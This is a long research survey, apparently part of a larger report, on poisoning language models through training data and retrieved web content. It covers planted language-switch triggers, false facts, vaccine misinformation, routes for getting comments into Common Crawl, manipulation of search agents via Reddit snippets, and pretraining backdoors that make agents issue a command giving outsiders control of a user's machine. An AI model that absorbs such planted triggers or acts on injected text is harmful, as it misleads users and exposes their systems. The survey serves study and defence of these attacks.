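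## Test texts planted in openly released models

The experiments with 250 planted documents used at most 260 billion tokens, and developers now train even small models on more than 50 times as many. Repeating the 72 runs at that scale would cost far too much. But some teams that were training an open model anyway have put harmless test texts into its corpus, so other researchers can study a full training run.

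Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) planted phrases that make a set of French-English models switch languages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) planted a similar trigger, false facts and invented events in two Swiss models. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues are smaller and exist only for research, but the repeated texts in their training data are the most carefully controlled.

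| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Planted texts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon | 1.5, 8 and 24 billion | 2 to 4 trillion | 25,600 samples for each of two triggers | Both triggers work |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | 50 conversations with a trigger, each included twice | Unknown |
| Hubble | 1 and 8 billion | 100 or 500 billion | Short texts, with up to 256 copies of each | Models remember them less well in the larger corpus |

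### The language switch in Gaperon

Godey and colleagues chose two sequences of three Latin words, one to switch the model's output from English to French and the other to switch it to German. Each planted sample was a natural English text that contained one of the sequences and then continued in the target language. The team spread the samples through the corpus so that each model trained on each sample once. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the French samples were about 156 million tokens apart.

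The team then took 1,000 documents from a newer web crawl, added a trigger and counted how often each model switched to the right language:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2,000 | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 4 trillion | 500 | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 2 trillion | 83 | 99.3% | 99.0% |

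The smallest model is the most informative because it trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues stopped at 40. It shows that a small model can learn a backdoor during a very long training run, but Gaperon used about 100 times as many planted samples for each trigger as the 250 documents in the gibberish attack. Every Gaperon model had the same number of planted samples per trigger, so the results can't show how few would have been enough.

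The larger models switched more reliably, although size was not the only difference between them. The 24-billion-parameter model trained on half as many tokens as the 8-billion one, so its planted share was twice as high. But the 8-billion model switched more reliably than the smallest model despite having a lower planted share, which suggests that size itself helped.

The number of tokens in the planted texts is less clear. Godey and colleagues list the texts' share of the 8-billion-parameter model's corpus as 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, in a column labelled as a percentage. If the figure is a percentage, the texts total 1 million tokens, or about 20 for each of the 51,200 samples, which is too short for an English text and a continuation. If it is actually a fraction, they total 100 million tokens, or nearly 2,000 per sample. That is close to the 2,048-token sequences in the earlier German experiment by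 Souly and colleagues, and Souly also helped supply the Gaperon data. So the Gaperon samples were probably long texts, each containing a short trigger.

The published accuracy figures also don't cover phrases that only resemble the triggers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) describes a suitable control, with ten fake Latin triggers per language that match the real one in length. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), classifiers that recognise which language a model is processing failed to detect the French trigger in the middle layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, so a defence that watches for French-like activity there would miss it. The study also discusses the idea that such a trigger works only if the model already knows the target language. French made up 24–39% of Gaperon's training data, so the planted samples only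 had to teach the model when to use it.

### Test questions that reached a corpus by accident

Godey and colleagues also studied short texts that nobody had planted. HellaSwag is a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short passage, and many of its passages come from the how-to website WikiHow. They searched the training data of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the last sentence of each WikiHow question followed by its correct answer. They found exact matches for 19% of the questions, with a median of 12 copies per matched question.

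The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 72.4% on all the WikiHow questions and 76.7% on the ones with matches, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Seven other models also did better on the matched questions, by 0.5 to 2.6 points, so some of the gain probably comes from those questions being easier. The leaked copies perhaps account for the remaining two to four points, but this estimate is uncertain because the other models may have trained on some of the same web pages. This result is one of the few signs that about a dozen copies of a short text in a real corpus can change a model's choices, although the change here was a preference for the leaked words themselves.

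Quality filters can make such leaks more common. Godey and colleagues put 35 questions from three tests, each with its answer, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and scored them all with four filters. The filter the OLMo 2 developers used ranked every question from two of the tests in the top 5% of documents. Keeping only that top 5% would raise these questions' share of the corpus about twentyfold. The Gaperon team's own filter did not favour them much. Some filters might therefore keep a claim about kettles far more often if it is written as a question with a clear answer than if it is a remark on an ordinary page.

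### The Apertus trigger, which nobody is known to have tested

Apertus comes from two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In its planted conversations, a user asks a question in English and adds an invented string of characters, and the assistant replies in German. Hernández-Cano and colleagues wrote 50 conversations and included each one twice. They kept the number very low to limit side effects and because few people had studied poisoning at such a low level.

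The conversations appeared only in the early stages of pretraining, up to about 7 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model and 9 trillion for the 70-billion one. Each model then trained on at least 6 trillion tokens of other text and went through ordinary post-training, which never reinforced the behaviour. For the smaller model, the early stage lasted nearly 1.7 million updates, so a planted conversation came up about once in 17,000 updates. It may have come up less often, because the team did not use all of the 8.6 trillion tokens it had prepared for that stage.

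There is no known published test of whether the trigger works. A positive result would be strong evidence that a small fixed number of texts can be enough, because the 8-billion-parameter model trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the gibberish attack failed with 100 documents even in much smaller corpora, and the Apertus trigger also had to persist through trillions of tokens of later training.

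The effects of the other texts planted in Apertus are also unknown. The team planted false facts about Pokémon, each in 50 documents written as fan posts, dialogues or dense paragraphs of reworded statements. These claims competed with true statements about the same characters elsewhere in the corpus. The team also included documents about 100 fictional events, repeated 10, 100 or 1,000 times. They held back about a quarter of these documents, which makes it possible to test whether a model has learned about the events or only memorised the wording.

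Other releases contain similar unused material. Gaperon includes 130 entries about things that don't exist, which its developers have reserved for later study. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes 60,000 planted documents, 0.01% of its training mix. They were meant for experiments on backdoors and false beliefs, which the team did not pursue. Training, the expensive part of these experiments, is already done, so testing a released model with a known trigger would cost very little.

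### Repetition without recitation

Hernández-Cano and colleagues did report results for another set of planted texts, passages from out-of-copyright books that appeared up to 128 times. They had trained Apertus with Goldfish loss, a method for stopping models from reciting their training data. It leaves about 2% of the tokens out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The 50 tokens before each token determine whether it is left out. Every exact copy of a long passage therefore has the same gaps, and a model reciting the passage repeatedly reaches tokens it wasn't trained to predict there.

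The method worked. The team gave the models the start of each passage and measured how much the model's next 500 tokens overlapped with the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the 70-billion-parameter model always chose the most probable next token, the overlap was 0.178 for passages it had never seen and 0.188 for those it had seen 128 times.

The repeats still made the model's continuations of the passages less repetitive, even though it had not learned to recite them. Under the same conditions, 22.9% of the tokens in its continuations of unseen passages were distinct, a low share because it tended to get stuck in loops. For passages it had seen 128 times, the figure was 31.3%. The difference almost vanished when the team sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it would be easy to miss in normal use.

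Goldfish loss would do little against the kettle sentence. The sentence is about 25 tokens long, so the 50 tokens before any position in it always include text from the surrounding page. That text is different on each of the 250 pages, so the gaps fall in different places, and a token missing from one copy would almost certainly be present in the next. The same weakness showed up with famous texts. The models could largely recite only 22 of the 10,672 planted passages, all from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which are on the web in many slightly different versions.

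### The same copies in a larger corpus

The texts that Wei and colleagues planted in Hubble are much closer in length to the kettle sentence. They total 79.9 million tokens in 818,000 training sequences, with at most one planted text per sequence, so they average about 98 tokens. They include book passages, short biographies, chats and exam questions. The team randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer texts at the higher counts. The team also removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched a planted text, to keep the counts accurate.

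Wei and colleagues planted the same texts in a corpus of 100 billion tokens and one of 500 billion, where the texts made up 0.08% and 0.016% of the total. Models of both sizes memorised the texts better when trained on the smaller corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive data with more text. The comparison shows the direction of the effect, but two corpus sizes are too few to establish that five times as many copies would exactly make up for five times as much text.

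The timing of the planted texts also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with the texts confined to different phases of pretraining, and found that models can forget a text if it stops appearing in the training data. They therefore recommend placing sensitive data early. Apertus showed the opposite pattern among the 5% of book passages it remembered most strongly, with those from the first 9 trillion tokens remembered better than those from the next 3 trillion. But the two sets contained different passages, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that one set may have been easier to learn. The Hubble result from Wei and colleagues is more reliable because they designed those runs to test timing.

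### How a fixed count and a relative frequency can both matter

The Hubble result seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant as the corpus grows. Part of the reason may be that they mostly used larger models with larger corpora, whereas Wei and colleagues kept the model the same size while the corpus grew fivefold, so no increase in model size offset the dilution. This can't be the whole explanation, because 250 documents also worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments when the corpus size varied fourfold and the model size stayed the same.

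The amount that the model has to learn may matter more. Suppose that a model gives each token of a 98-token passage a probability of 1/50 before it has seen the passage. The information it needs in order to recite the passage with certainty is

$$98 \times \log_2 50 \approx 550 \text{ bits}$$

Switching to French when triggered requires the model to learn far less than reciting a password does. It only has to recognise a phrase and respond in French, which it already knows how to write. The planted documents all teach this same rule, even though their other words differ, while each copy of a password helps the model remember only that password. Later training could weaken the model's memory of some of the 550 bits and ruin the recitation, but a single strong association between the phrase and French might survive.

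The two teams also measured success differently. The gibberish backdoor far exceeded its threshold, so it could have become much weaker in the larger corpora and still counted as a success. Memorisation scores have no threshold, so they show even small declines.

No known experiment has planted both a trigger and a set of passages in the same models while changing only the size of the corpus. Such an experiment would show whether the kind of learning explains the disagreement. If it does, a model trained on a larger corpus might lose the ability to recite the kettle sentence's 25 tokens but still connect the brand with danger, which is much simpler to learn.

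### The same words or new ones

All 250 copies of the kettle sentence have the same wording. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested whether identical wording matters by resuming the pretraining of partly trained OLMo models and inserting invented passages, some repeated word for word and others paraphrased. Each exposure slightly raised the probability that the model assigned to the facts in a passage, and training on other text then gradually undid the gain. Models forgot facts faster when the passage had always appeared in the same words.

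This pattern would also explain the Hubble result. If a text appears 256 times, there are about 390 million tokens between copies in the smaller corpus and nearly 2 billion in the larger one. The model has five times as long to forget each copy before the next, and when copies are far enough apart, the gains from each stop accumulating.

A model can also remember a sentence without being able to use the information in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the rest. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce it but answered few of the questions. They answered most of them correctly when each person had several biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. A model that sees a single wording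 can learn a person's birthplace as the word that follows a particular run of text, but when the wording varies, only the person's name reliably predicts the birthplace, so the model connects the two.

Those experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. Later work complicates the advice to vary the wording. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* found that a near-copy with some words changed could add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Memorisation depended much more on shared wording than on shared meaning, so a thorough paraphrase does little to help a model recite a text. But the model that Sun, Miller and colleagues trained on reworded versions of absurd facts still retained those facts for a long time. Varied wording therefore seems better for teaching a model a claim, although exact copies seem better for teaching it to recite the text.

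Hubble allows a more direct comparison because Wei and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and planted only one of each pair, chosen at random. Anyone can check whether a model favours the planted wording over the other. They also released models trained on paraphrases of some planted texts, which can be compared with the models trained on exact copies.

The word order of the kettle sentence may matter as much as its lack of variety. If the sentence starts with the brand name and "dangerous" follows soon after, the name is a good predictor of the warning, and the model has little else to rely on because the 250 pages around the sentence are different. If the brand name comes only at the end, the model could learn to complete the sentence without learning to say anything about the brand when a user asks.

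## Repeated false claims, in the laboratory and on the open web

People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The effect occurs even when people know the correct answer.

A language model can come to repeat a falsehood for a simpler reason. Next-token training makes the words of a text more probable whether or not they are true. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) used the illusory truth effect as an analogy and tested how much repetition it takes to replace facts that a model already knows. Teaching a model the kettle sentence is easier, because the model has no earlier knowledge of the brand to overcome.

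### Replacing facts that a model knows

Churina and colleagues used four sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 well-known facts and paired each with a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. Their training texts stated one answer or the other in the style of encyclopaedias, news reports, forum posts, social media and academic papers. They then continued each model's pretraining on these texts alone, with the wrong answer in 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of them.

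The corpus therefore contained no unrelated text to dilute the claims. Each update used four texts of up to 256 tokens, and a run lasted nearly 12,000 updates. The model saw about 900 texts per fact, or up to 230,000 tokens, compared with 6,250 tokens for all 250 copies of the kettle sentence.

To measure what a model believed, the team compared the probabilities of the correct answer $y^+$ and the wrong answer $y^-$ after a question $x$:

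$$\Delta LL = \log P(y^+ \mid x) - \log P(y^- \mid x)$$

If a model gives Paris a probability of 0.8 and Marseille 0.001, the difference between their natural log probabilities is 6.7. The difference is negative when the model gives Marseille the higher probability. The team also had the models write answers and counted how many matched the correct answer, the planted one or neither.

| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Written answers that gave the planted falsehood |
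|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and up to 64% in the largest model |

The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for all exposures from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results support it only for the two highest exposures. At every exposure, typically a quarter to a third of answers matched neither the planted answer nor the correct one. The remaining answers were false or correct in roughly the same proportion as the training texts. At 10% exposure, for example, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer 8% of the time and the correct one 64% of the time, so about one in nine of its clear answers was false. This is close to what the simple $k/(k+c)$ formula predicts for $k$ planted texts and $c$ true ones. About 90 false texts per fact had little effect because about 800 true ones contradicted them.

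The models' preferences changed in steps, staying flat for many updates and then moving quickly towards the false answers. When every text was false, the shift was visible after about 1,000 updates. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, but at 1,024 tokens per update it is about a million, or 20,000 per fact. Some answers changed much sooner. For example, in a run where half the texts were false, the 3-billion-parameter model named the Lusitania instead of the Titanic after 100 updates. By then it had been trained on an average of eight texts about each fact, although each text made up a quarter of its batch.

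Churina and colleagues also looked for the layers where the false answers appeared. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 36 layers, the switch from the true answer to the false one was concentrated in layers 25 to 36 whenever at least half the texts were false. When the model was asked which animal runs fastest, for instance, "cheetah" scored higher than "tiger" until about layer 28, where the order reversed.

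The team then replaced the internal state at one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, with the state from a clean model. This restored the correct preference in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the last eight layers. But a state that close to the output already contains most of the answer, so the result does not show that the model stores the fact in those layers.

The false answers carried over to some new ways of asking. After training, a model answered "ball" to both a direct question and a true-or-false question about hockey, but it often produced malformed text when it had to reply in a fixed format. Correct answers also became rarer in Russian, but there the model gave unclear answers more often than the planted one.

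Early in training, models could also give fluent reasons for the falsehoods, for example that helium has an atomic number of 4 because it has four protons. After more than 1,000 updates, requests for an explanation often produced loops of repeated words. One model asked to explain why Marseille is the capital of France wrote a post asking for travel tips.

The 3-billion-parameter models' average scores on HellaSwag fell from 52.9% to between 36.7% and 40.8%, depending on the exposure. This looks like general damage from training on a narrow range of text, although Churina and colleagues attribute it to the falsehoods. Their control model of the same size, trained for as long on clean data, lost about as much: 15 to 17 percentage points by its later checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter models lost more, but had no such control. As in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals, further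 training seems to explain most of the damage first linked to the falsehoods.

### Vaccine misinformation at one token in 100,000

An earlier study mixed false claims into a large amount of other text. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes this simulated attack by Alber, Yang and colleagues. They were part of neurosurgeon Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and published the study in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025.

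The team planted false medical articles in The Pile, a widely used training corpus that includes papers from the medical database PubMed. They generated 150,000 such articles with AI in 24 hours. In an experiment quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles containing false claims about vaccines. The model trained on this data produced 4.8% more harmful content.

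That wording could mean a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If 20 in 100 completions had been harmful before, a relative rise would bring the number to about 21, and a rise in percentage points would bring it to about 25. The test prompts were also adversarial, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary patient would get false advice.

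The same review reports that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Benchmarks average over fixed questions on many subjects, so a model can get worse on one topic without visibly lowering its score. Researchers can find the decline only by testing the model on that topic, so they have to suspect a problem there first.

Alber and colleagues proposed a defence that does not require knowing what an attacker planted. They checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught about 92% of the harmful answers, and about 81% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This works in medicine because such databases exist, but there is no comparable database for checking claims about which kettles are safe.

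The 0.001% came to a million tokens, which is large compared with the amounts in later experiments. It is more than twice the 420,000 tokens that Souly and colleagues needed for a gibberish backdoor, and 160 times the total for the kettle sentence. The vaccine articles averaged 500 tokens each, so the study does not show what 2,000 copies of a single sentence would have done.

### Getting a claim from a web page into a corpus

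In both studies, researchers put the false claims directly into the training data, which an outsider cannot do. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders have practical ways to add content indirectly. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages later. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* recounts that an attacker can buy a listed domain after its registration expires and put new content there. An attacker can also edit sources that developers are known to use, such as Wikipedia.

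In that later paper, Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI point out that these routes cover only a small part of the training data. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. They instead studied comment sections, which appear on all kinds of sites.

Graf and colleagues took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open corpora. In their copies of the pages, they replaced comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with the tools the Dolma 3 developers had used.

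| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment remains when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five steps | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 randomly chosen pages to get a comment into 250 documents of the final corpus. Most of those pages have no comment section, however. An attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 comments, because about 4% of comments pass the remaining steps.

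Posting that many might be harder than it sounds. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account. The calculation also assumes that every comment gets past spam filters and moderators, and stays up until a crawler visits. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming real ones, so they did not measure how many would stay up that long on real sites.

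The corpus filters gave little protection because they evaluate whole pages. Pages with a planted comment passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. One page passed with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The team also had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get them past the filters, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate. Developers could get more protection by removing comments before filtering, or by filtering them separately from the main text.

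Online adverts turned out to be useless to an attacker. The team found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, and none contained a text advert. Websites usually load adverts after the page itself, often in a separate frame, so the adverts' words never reach the extracted text.

### What planted comments did to models

The same team then pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, at about 40 tokens per parameter. They added short texts that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault. For each pair, they used 40 different texts, which together made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

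Judging by the published examples, each text was about 60 tokens long. At the lowest share, the smallest model would have been trained on each text about 11 times, and the largest about 220 times. The experiment is therefore one of the closest to the kettle sentence, though it varied only the amount of planted text, not the length of each text.

The researchers tested each model on 20 new questions about each pair of rivals. They compared the probability of an answer favouring one side, such as Citroen, with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models preferred the planted side 51–57% of the time. The table shows the rise above that level in percentage points, averaged over three pairs, before and after fine-tuning on chat and safety data.

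| Parameters | Before, 0.001% | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After, 0.001% | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

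These results also bear on whether the share or the absolute amount of planted text matters. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on about 270,000 planted tokens. Their preferences rose by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in share, which favours the absolute amount. But the 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the largest model at 0.001% were also trained on similar amounts (600,000 and 520,000 tokens), and their preferences rose by 16.0 and 11.2 points, so dilution may have had some effect there. Neither comparison settles the question, because the models in each also differ in size.

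Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. For the two largest, the remaining increases are small and do not grow consistently with the planted share, so they could be noise. The texts in the table had labels marking a user and an assistant, which few web comments would have. When Graf and colleagues removed all labels, the largest model showed no effect after fine-tuning, even at a planted share of 0.1%.

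This is hard to reconcile with the pretraining experiments of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, where untriggered preferences planted at a total share of 0.1% persisted after post-training. Their models had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained on less text per preference than the largest model here was at the same total share. The two teams used different post-training data, which might explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this.

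Changing a model's preference may also take much more text than planting a gibberish backdoor. At about 50 tokens each, 250 surviving comments would supply 12,500 tokens, half the smallest amount in the experiment, an amount that raised the smallest model's preference by only 3 points. Matching the 520,000 tokens that shifted the largest model's preference by 11 points would take about 10,400 surviving comments, or about 260,000 posted ones, and most of the effect would disappear in fine-tuning.

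### Propaganda already in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes millions of propaganda articles, partly with AI tools. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched for the network's pages in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so the network's share is small, but it could be larger for particular subjects or languages.

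This shows that the pages are in the archive. To find out whether a model had learned such material, DFRLab gave the opening sentence of an article to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta without chat training, and let it continue the text. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles appeared, so the team could test only other material.

| Material | What Common Crawl holds | Did the model reproduce it? |
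|---|---|---|
| Pravda's English site | About 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Untestable, since most of it is too recent |
| One article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of a campaign called Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites | Pages with no article text | No |
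| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Readable text | Yes, almost word for word |

The Glassbridge articles, like the adverts, failed to spread because their sites load the text with a script. Common Crawl's software does not run the script, so the archive saved empty pages.

The number of archived pages was a poor predictor of what the model could recite. This may be because 10,000 different pages can each appear only once or twice, while the RT article appeared many times word for word. The number of copies of the RT article in the training data is also unknown, because developers filter the archive before training and other websites may have copied the article.

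None of these tests measured a change in the model's answers. A model can reproduce an article about biolabs from its first sentence and still answer that the article's claim is false. The audit shows that the Pravda material was in the data, and that the RT article and the press release were both in the data and memorised. DFRLab concludes that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy, which is possible but untested.

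The audit also describes complete retraining as the only way to remove harmful content from a model's weights, and cites the finding about 250 documents as a reason for concern. But Souly and colleagues used those documents to make models produce gibberish, not political opinions, and they found that a little targeted fine-tuning could greatly weaken a backdoor.

### Text that a model reads when it answers

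Much of what people call poisoning involves no training. In June 2026, 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reported that as few as 13 words on a site such as Reddit could sway AI search tools. One blog post shared the story under the title *All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words*, which makes the technique sound like a more efficient version of the 250-document attack.

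The experiment behind the story did not change any model's weights. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied agents that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report on the results, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). For questions on the same topic, these searches often return the same few pages, including Reddit threads that anyone can add to. The team intercepted the search results and added text to them instead of posting on Reddit.

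In one test, researchers added a 12-word recommendation for an invented Mexican restaurant to the search snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin, Texas. When asked for the best Mexican restaurants nearby, an agent recommended the invented one and cited the thread. Across several topics, changing one page's snippet got the promoted name into 38–51% of reports, assuming that the search engine returned the changed snippet. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, the name appeared in 30–53% of reports, even though the added text was at most 4% of a thread. These results come from three open research systems. Testing commercial systems would have meant planting text on the live web.

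A single copy of these 13 words on the right page can be enough to influence the agent, because it reads them while writing about that subject, alongside only a limited number of other sources. In pretraining, the model would see the same 13 words among billions of others, long before anyone asked the question.

The remedies also differ. Retrieved text stops affecting an agent once a moderator deletes it or the developer blocks the site, but deleting a web page does not change a model that has already trained on it. The medical review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers hostile text in retrieved documents often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools already in use.

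An agent can retrieve a Reddit comment today, and a crawler can collect the same comment to train a future model. Asking the model the same question with its search tools switched off helps separate the two effects. If the false claim disappears from the answer, it came from the retrieved page. If it remains, a model whose training data ended before the comment appeared can serve as a comparison, since it cannot have learned the claim from that comment.

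## Stating a behaviour against demonstrating it

A recommendation on a web page can influence an agent that reads it, even if the page contains no example of an agent following it. Most of the planted training texts described so far contained examples of the target behaviour, such as gibberish after a trigger or an answer that favours one car maker. If a model also adopts behaviour that its training data only states, an attacker can use ordinary prose, which developers would find harder to notice than many sample conversations.

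### A small effect in 2023

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, trained models on statements that conflicted with the examples. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on conversations in which the assistant refused to advise on injured or infected body parts but helped with broken objects, such as a chair. The training data also included prose statements that the model should answer questions about certain other body parts, which never appeared in the conversations. When a user asked about one of these, the model could either refuse, as it had been shown, or answer, as the statements said it should.

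Answers in the training data began with "Sure" and refusals with "Sorry", so Meinke and Evans measured how far the statements shifted the balance between those two words:

$$\text{shift} = \ln\frac{P_{\text{both}}(\text{Sure})}{P_{\text{both}}(\text{Sorry})} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{examples}}(\text{Sure})}{P_{\text{examples}}(\text{Sorry})}$$

Here $P_{\text{both}}$ comes from a model trained on conversations and statements, and $P_{\text{examples}}$ from one trained on the conversations alone. Meinke and Evans also included statements telling the model to refuse questions about certain objects, and reversed the sign for those. The average shift over 20 runs was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. A shift of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, so a 1% probability of answering would become 1.8%. Meinke and Evans instead compare the shift to a rise from 1% to 3%.

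A second experiment tested whether statements affect larger models more. The training examples were profiles of teachers, with 80% men on one continent and 80% women on another. According to the statements, a country missing from the examples broke its continent's pattern. The shift was 0.31 for the smallest GPT-3 model, with 0.4 billion parameters, and 0.52 for the largest, with 175 billion. A shift of 0.52 would raise a probability of 20% to about 30%, whereas a model that fully reflected the statements would have given about 90%.

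Some of the effect depended on words shared between the statements and the test. When the statements avoided the exact words "male" and "female", the largest model's shift fell from 0.52 to 0.35. It fell to 0.22 when the statements named only cities and the test named the country. The remaining shift suggests that the model used some of the statements' meaning, since it had to connect a city with its country.

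Meinke and Evans speculated that attackers might one day use "declarative poisoning attacks", but were not concerned about the models of the time. They phrased each instruction in 200 ways because earlier research had found that paraphrases helped models apply information from their training data.

### Agents that act on a written rule

In October 2026, a team led by Xinyan Hu and Pingbang Hu reported a working attack of this kind in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was planted. They then trained each model to act as an agent that carries out requests by typing commands on a computer. This post-training used fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, and contained no planted text.

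The attack was meant to make the agent issue one fixed command that would let an outsider run programs on the user's machine. The planted demonstrations were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The declarations were technical prose that presented the command as the expected response to the trigger. Neither kind of text used the conversation format that the agent would later learn.

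The team also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger was a string that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so an attacker would have to place it where the agent would read it. The ordinary trigger was a family of strings that certain users would naturally include in their requests.

For each of about 1,000 test requests, the team sampled 32 responses and counted the request as a success if at least one contained the command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figures are the share of all responses that contained the command. The table shows averages over three training runs, measured at the end of post-training.

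| Trigger | Parameters | Declarations, 32 attempts | Declarations, one attempt | Demonstrations, 32 attempts | Demonstrations, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
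| Rare | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 4-billion-parameter agent therefore issued the command in about half of its responses to the ordinary trigger, but in fewer than one in 50 of its responses to the rare one. The 32-attempt figure makes a weak backdoor look stronger, though by less than one might expect. If every request had the same chance $p$ of producing the command, the chance of at least one success would be

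$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

In the run where the rare trigger worked best, $p$ was 4.0%, so this formula gives 73%. The measured figure was only 20%, so the backdoor must have worked repeatedly on some requests and never on most of the others.

The ordinary trigger worked as well with new strings from the same family as with strings from the planted texts (92.0% against 92.2% after fine-tuning). The model had therefore learned a category of trigger rather than a list of strings. Without a trigger, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of responses, and models trained without planted text never issued it. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on tests of general ability.

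### Larger models and later stages of training

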